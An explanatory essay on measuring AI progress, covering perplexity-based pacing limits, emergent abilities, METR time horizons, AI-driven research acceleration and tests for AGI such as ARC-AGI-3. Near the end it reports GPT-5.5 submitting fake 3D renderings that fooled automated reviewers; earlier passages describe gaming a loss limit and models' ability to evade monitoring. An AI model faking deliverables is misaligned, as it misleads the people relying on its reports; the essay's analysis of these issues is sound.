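In November 2026 the choice of scale became a safety policy question. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, and not cross each limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called the text-prediction score the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

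The score is perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the pretraining loss. GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7, which means its uncertainty about the next token was about the same as in a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code. Code is an odd basis for an IQ, since a model could become much better at predicting it without improving as much at history or conversation.

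Perplexity remains useful when models reach full marks on ordinary benchmarks, and a company can measure it before turning a model into a product. Pachocki also acknowledged several faults, including that it ignores improvements made after pretraining and that nobody knows how low it can go.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, objecting mainly that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Besides the gap in scores between GPT-4o and o1, he points to o3, which has almost the same loss as both, about 0.90. It scores 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, 22 points more than GPT-4o (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A loss limit of 0.88 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score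 130, 133 and 140.

Some of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 may come from training on the kinds of task in the index. Kaplan's argument still holds, because a limit meant to prevent harm has to cover what a model can do, whether or not the skill is general.

Kaplan also thinks the score is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, he argues that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words that do occur.

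A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the company trains the model to give those tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each one adds 20.7 to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.10. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would report 0.86, two thirds of the way back to GPT-4's loss. Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors would catch the obvious tricks but might struggle to decide whether other changes count as tricks, such as training models to predict several tokens at once. They still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve later.

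Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Alongside the loss, he would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's index could serve as the first measure, so his proposal still allows for a single scale of capability. The other two need separate tests, because two models with the same index score could differ greatly in how well they hide what they are doing.

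## Do AI abilities improve gradually or in sudden jumps?

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as developers add computation, but in 2022 many of the abilities people want from them, such as translation, arithmetic and writing code, seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Researchers could not predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, so a dangerous one might appear without warning.

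They plotted models' accuracy on benchmark tasks against scale. In a typical graph, accuracy stayed near random guessing up to a certain size and then rose steeply. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they documented over 100 emergent abilities. The ability to do arithmetic after seeing a few examples appeared at 13 billion parameters. Models first scored above chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, at 175 billion parameters, with about 13 times as much training computation.

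### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which have to be right, and a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability $p^{10}$:

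| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 50% to 80% per step is a big improvement, but it barely shows in the right-hand column, while going from 90% to 99% adds 55 points. Someone who graphs only completed tasks will see a long flat stretch and then a leap, although the model was getting better throughout. Pass marks have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises steadily with the logarithm of scale but becomes a vertical step if the benchmark reports only whether it is above a threshold.

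Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how close each answer was to the correct one, and the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. By choosing a strict enough scoring rule, they even made "emergent abilities" appear in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

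This is good evidence that scoring produced many of the reported jumps, but not that it produced all of them. The three researchers accepted that some jumps could be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

### Do users see a jump anyway?

One reply is that users care about whole tasks. A tax return with nine of ten steps correct is still wrong, so a model that goes from completing 35% of returns correctly to 90% has become useful to people who need one done, even if its accuracy per step rose smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but improves steadily under a finer measure.

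The reply is right about usefulness, but it doesn't support the more worrying claim that nobody can predict the jump. A developer who knows that accuracy per step has reached 90% and is still rising can work out that the success rate for whole tasks will soon rise sharply.

Real work also allows for more failure than the table does. If a user can easily check the result, three independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, give about a 72% chance that at least one succeeds. Most jobs consist of many tasks of different lengths, which a model will learn to do at different times. The job may therefore change gradually even if each task goes suddenly from impossible to easy.

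On some tasks, models have not yet jumped from failure to success. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index.

### What later studies found

Some thresholds remain even when performance is scored on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. It then rose gradually, but extrapolating from results above that level of loss would not have predicted the improvement.

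*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a cleaner example, a retrieval problem that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing how answers are scored would not remove this requirement. The problem is artificial, though, and it is unclear how many useful skills have such a strict requirement.

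*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) helps explain how sudden jumps and smooth improvement can coexist. It reports that models learn individual skills abruptly, at partly random moments in training, when they learn which earlier parts of a text to attend to. The researchers could bring out a skill early by patching a few of the components responsible for it. Larger models learn such skills sooner on average. The total loss still falls smoothly because it reflects a huge number of skills learned at different times. Similarly, a child may learn to ride a bicycle in one afternoon, while the share of a town's children who can ride rises gradually.

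Randomness in training is one reason the loss curve does not show which abilities will appear next. It also means that one model's lack of a skill is only weak evidence that models of its size and design cannot learn it, since another training run might have produced the skill.

### Time horizons

Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. The evaluator METR instead compares leading models over time by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

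*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people about a second, and one of the easiest was picking out which of four files was a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience and recorded over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, or the researchers' own estimate for the 21 tasks nobody had timed.

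Each model then tried each task about eight times. METR fitted a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds of success are $h$ to $t$. A model with a two-hour horizon then has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task (odds of 4 to 1) and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task (odds of 1 to 4).

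A model's time horizon is much shorter if it has to be more reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. If models failed only through random slips, at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter ($\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.8 = 3.1$). The larger gap suggests that some tasks of a given length are much harder for a model than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports this, reporting that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

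A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do whatever an employee does in two hours. METR's testers were new to each task, and in one comparison contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that rate, a two-hour METR task might take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes. The tasks also have clear instructions and checkable answers. METR expects horizons for other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, although it has found similar exponential growth in other fields.

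### The latest trend

GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) revised the estimate in January using a larger set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a little over four months.

Models then began to exceed what the test could measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

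*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, presents results from a new test that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from The Information's coverage that the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon has grown from two seconds to 40 hours in under eight years, or about 16 doublings.

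Progress is less clear on tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which may explain much of the difference. But rating the evaluations only as useful or not useful could also hide steady improvement, as Schaeffer's argument suggests.

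The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make individual models' horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. A gap of that size between one model and the next is therefore not good evidence of a sudden jump.

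Whether the trend looks smooth also depends on the axis used to plot it. On a logarithmic axis, time horizons follow a fairly straight line that has become steeper. On an ordinary axis, they stay near zero for years and then rise sharply. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that neither graph is the true one, because AI capability has no unit equivalent to degrees Celsius. Nobody knows whether going from 20 hours to 40 is a bigger improvement than going from one hour to two. "Gradual" and "sudden" therefore describe progress on a particular measure, and two people who use different measures can disagree without either being wrong.

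### Is progress itself speeding up?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. It based this estimate on an 11-week investigation between August and October 2026, in which its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The company's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the preceding year and a half.

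That number is less certain than it appears. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later progress look faster by comparison.

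Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks unreleased models rule out the view that Anthropic made one leap, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone could still argue for that view from public releases alone. METR is more cautious than Mowshowitz, but it also found that the unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump.

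METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research now accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of METR's reasons are secret. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main categories as intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the most important question, which is what caused the acceleration.

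METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, but it suggests that a newer model can make researchers considerably more productive than its predecessor did.

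Anthropic's safety threshold shows how a cutoff can make gradual acceleration look like a sudden change. In August the company said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is unimportant in itself, but crossing the threshold brings obligations.

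### How gradual progress could produce a break

If AI speeds up AI research, that research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, progress that would take many years at the current rate happens in months.

Suppose the next doubling of some measure of capability takes 12 months, and each doubling lets researchers achieve the next in half the time. The doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, so ten of them fit into two years. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last because the easy ideas are gone, ten doublings take about 16 years. Capability doesn't jump at any moment in either case, but someone who checked once a year would describe the first as an explosion. Which case is closer to reality depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster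 than the problems get harder.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to estimate how large that contribution already is. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for other assumptions, and for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates that it would take very roughly ten times as much.

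This fits an informal poll in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that AI made them 12 times faster, though METR treats the poll as very loose evidence. It also shows how strongly other inputs limit progress, since tenfold labour produced only a twofold gain. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and several forecasters have since predicted earlier dates for advanced AI. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part the argument depends on most.

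### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual transition in 2018. He argued that because many people are trying to build useful AI, someone will have a system that already changes the world a great deal before anyone has a slightly better one that transforms it. His test for a gradual transition is whether world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so a gradual transition would give years of unmistakable warning.

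Eliezer Yudkowsky expects much less warning. He thinks regulation and slow-moving institutions may keep AI from adding much to the economy until very late, while a company can use AI on its own research without anyone's permission. He also argues that human brains evolved gradually and are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans went to the moon. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build rockets, so easy gains in that ability remained, whereas AI companies are looking hard for such gains.

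The time-horizon trend supports Christiano's view, because each leading model has had a slightly worse predecessor. The economic evidence fits his view less well, because AI already seems to account for most of a doubling in one company's rate of progress, while world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. In 2021, Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which is slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though both had thought it unlikely.

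### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of 37 technological trends. In its 2020 summary, it reported ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The most dramatic was the development of nuclear weapons, which increased explosive energy per kilogram by the equivalent of several thousand years of earlier progress.

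One in four is probably too high as a base rate for AI. AI Impacts searched for jumps and took suggestions of likely cases, and many of the trends cover centuries, so the chance in any given decade is far lower. The choice of measure matters here too. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first nuclear weapons were extremely expensive. Still, the study shows that technology sometimes jumps.

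According to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that people looking back will be unable to find the turning point. Computers are a good precedent, since they changed almost every office without an obvious change in the rate of economic growth. But people still had to come up with the ideas for better computers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

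## Has any system passed the tests set for general intelligence?

If AGI arrives without a visible turning point, a test might still detect it. People have proposed tests of general intelligence since 1950, and machines have passed several of them. When a machine passes one, some people tend to conclude that it was a bad test, and others accuse them of moving the standard.

### Chess, the Turing test and the AI effect

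Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected a machine to be world chess champion by 1967. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought, and now saw that it didn't. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match the next year, and it could only play chess.

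Alan Turing's 1950 test took longer to pass. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the test with five-minute conversations. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers gave it a persona to play, and 36% of the time when they didn't. Hardly anyone concluded that AGI had arrived. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) argues that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI, and proposes a replacement in which the judge sets several days of remote work, with training and feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional.

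The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler turned it into a rule that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Under that rule, no machine could ever count as intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting in this way, which is one reason they fixed a list of ten abilities in advance. But people sometimes drop a test for a better reason than that a machine passed it.

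### When is it fair to change the test?

A test task stands in for an ability that nobody can observe directly. Chess stood in for general intelligence because people assumed that playing it superbly required being good at planning, learning and a lot else. That is more or less true of people, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superbly without that range of abilities, so chess stopped being a good test.

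So it is fair to change a test if the person changing it can name something that the ability implies and the machine still can't do, such as learning draughts. The fact that a machine passed isn't enough to show that the test was too easy. The new test also has to measure the same ability. If ordinary people can't pass it, it measures something above human level. It helps if the designers state a test's limits before any machine passes it, so that nobody can accuse them of inventing those limits to explain away the result.

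Critics should lose some confidence in their judgment when they change a test, even if the change is fair. A critic who has had to withdraw several tests has shown that they are bad at telling which tasks need general intelligence, which is a reason to doubt their next test, whether a machine passes or fails it.

### What the three versions of ARC-AGI ask

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a good case for applying these standards because ARC Prize has replaced its test twice while keeping its definition of AGI. The series is meant to measure the gap between current AI and AGI, using tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. François Chollet has said that AGI will be here when nobody can come up with such tasks any more.

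Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling every enclosed shape with yellow. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

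ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format of the original ARC-AGI but uses harder rules, which may interact or depend on context. Between two and ten members of the public, none with special training, tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved each one in the final set.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games have no instructions or stated goals. A player has to work out what counts as winning by pressing buttons and seeing what changes on a grid. Later levels require what the player learned in earlier ones.

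The third version also counts actions, since an efficient learner shouldn't need much trial and error. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level it took the median number of actions among those who finished. A system that finishes a level in more actions than that loses points. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

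### From under 1% to full marks in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in the trade magazine R&D World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the next models' scores as 0.43% and 0.18%, and describes what went wrong in 160 of their attempts. Most often, a model identified what a button did but didn't use this to work out how the game worked. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout.

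A model could win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions even though it mistook the effect of a click for teleporting its character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, but the second could not, and the model never recovered.

Scores rose quickly from July. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard harness figures from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). An adapter is a harness that uses the developer's own system for managing a model's memory.

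| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2, but without one it loses by 11 points.

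### What the harness changes

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play simple games. It found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, this raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

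According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. The Decoder also reports Chollet's more basic reason, that an AGI shouldn't need special help with a new task if ordinary people can handle it without instructions or tools.

OpenAI's harness seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. Astra's results also suggest that forgetting was its main problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. Still, the standard harness is useful for testing whether a model can tell what will matter later and write it down, a skill that matters in any job that lasts longer than the model's memory.

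The title of The Next Web's article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. With much the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, and that was on the public games, where it did better than on the hidden ones. Most of the rise to 99.9% must have come from the newer model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different complaint from independent researchers, that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That complaint doesn't fit this benchmark well either, since OpenAI already uses the two settings in its products.

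### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than AI, even once AI could finish the games. It now reports that when a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Because the test's designers had expected AI to fall short on efficiency, the result is much better evidence for the extension view than a perfect score on a test that everyone expected AI to pass.

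The action counts call for caution because they cover only a learner's experience, while Chollet's theory of intelligence also considers what the learner knows at the start. Astra started with far more knowledge than any human tester. It may also have practiced on similar games, which outsiders can't check.

The other reason is cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public, so the run cost at least $170 per hidden game. The cost is falling, however. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an open model, a single graphics processor and nine hours of computing time.

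### A step change, but not AGI

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but did not call it AGI. It had warned at the launch that full marks would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterwards. It explains that the games are simpler than real life because they have a narrow format and fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

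The competition results give another reason to agree. Frieder credits the high scores to many separate choices in design and training, most of them made for this contest. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Nobody would call a model that small a general intelligence, so a system can solve at least a third of those puzzles without being one. ARC Prize therefore had a fair reason to move on from the second version, and the same reasoning rules out chess as a test of general intelligence.

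The next change may be harder to defend. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target what ARC Prize calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize is also exploring how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. People with no training could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but hardly any of them could improve a neural network. ARC Prize could reply that its definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and that some humans learn to improve neural networks. But if most people would fail ARC-AGI-4, a machine's failure would no longer show that it falls short of an ordinary person.

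### The declarations of September 2026

Claims of arrival had started earlier and more modestly. In 2023 Microsoft researchers declared that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, as Scientific American recounts.

In September 2026, Greg Brockman made a bigger, though hedged, claim that the "AGI era" had begun. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that it had, and that people might later date AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. He emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer, since it can fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often faster than any person. In another interview, which AGI Society cites, he said he personally thought "we're there".

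On September 6, Jensen Huang posted only the words "AGI has arrived". Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

Other researchers were also unconvinced. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but requiring a system to do every trivial thing a child can do is a strict standard. Human abilities are also uneven, and most frameworks require a system to manage most tasks, not all of them. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made the stronger objection that a high score shows only that a system is good at what the benchmark measures. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant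 marketing term".

AGI Society responded on September 10 by comparing Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Besides the Turing test, they include:

- the Coffee Test, in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee
- the Robot Student Test, in which it enrols at a university and earns a degree
- the Employment Test, in which it does the jobs that people do for a living
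- the Lovelace Test, in which it creates something its designers can't explain from its design.

No single test is generally accepted, and several lacked direct evidence from Astra. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Coffee Test also does not settle the question for anyone whose definition of general intelligence excludes physical skills.

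AGI Society also warns about combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the declarations, but a more capable, unreleased model had found it. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. A company with one model for mathematics and another for office work might seem to have AGI even though neither model is general.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

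At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was the optimist. They agreed on ten tasks, here in shortened form:

1. Follow a new film, including the plot twists, and know when to laugh.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies without making anything up.
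4. Learn almost any new video game within hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

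They would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of general intelligence. On September 3, 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

That count was harsh even then, at least for tasks 4 and 10. Astra had just learned dozens of unfamiliar games, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. These games cover a lot, but they are all turn-based, so they don't cover "almost any" video game. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had converted the Navier–Stokes proof. This is only one proof, but a new solution to a famous problem should be harder to convert than most. The tasks about biographies, briefs and code depend on reliability, which is harder to show with a few examples.

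Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI but pointed to the ten tasks instead after Huang's post, and several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The dates don't support the accusation, since the bet is about ten months older than the definition. But Forrester is right that the tasks are very difficult. Only seven are below prize level, so a system that completes eight has to write or discover something of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel quality. Almost no human could pass, so failure would be weak evidence against AGI, although success would be excellent evidence for it.

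### Ordinary work

Failure at everyday work is more telling, because ordinary people do that work. Alongside the 99.9%, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports more modest scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office automation, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests longer professional tasks. The AutomationBench score is more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%. OpenAI's tables don't include human scores, though, so a reader can't tell whether an office worker would score higher or lower than Astra.

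OpenAI also has a benchmark, GDPval, that compares AI with professionals on economically valuable tasks, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). The omission is odd because the company defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compared models with people more directly. They gave the models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked it by the standards they apply to colleagues. AI had failed every task in an earlier trial, but in October Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. That is rapid progress, but if a colleague did only two thirds of each task, somebody else would have to find and fix the rest. Hong later found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the employee standard either.

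Results on freelance work are similar, though older. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects, from 3D modelling to data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *AI打工大排行* that the best system completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, before Astra came out. Human reviewers are worth the expense because automated reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. On one project, that model submitted fake renderings, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model.

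### Which definitions does current AI meet?

The answer for the best models of December 2026 depends heavily on the definition:

| Definition or test | Met? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
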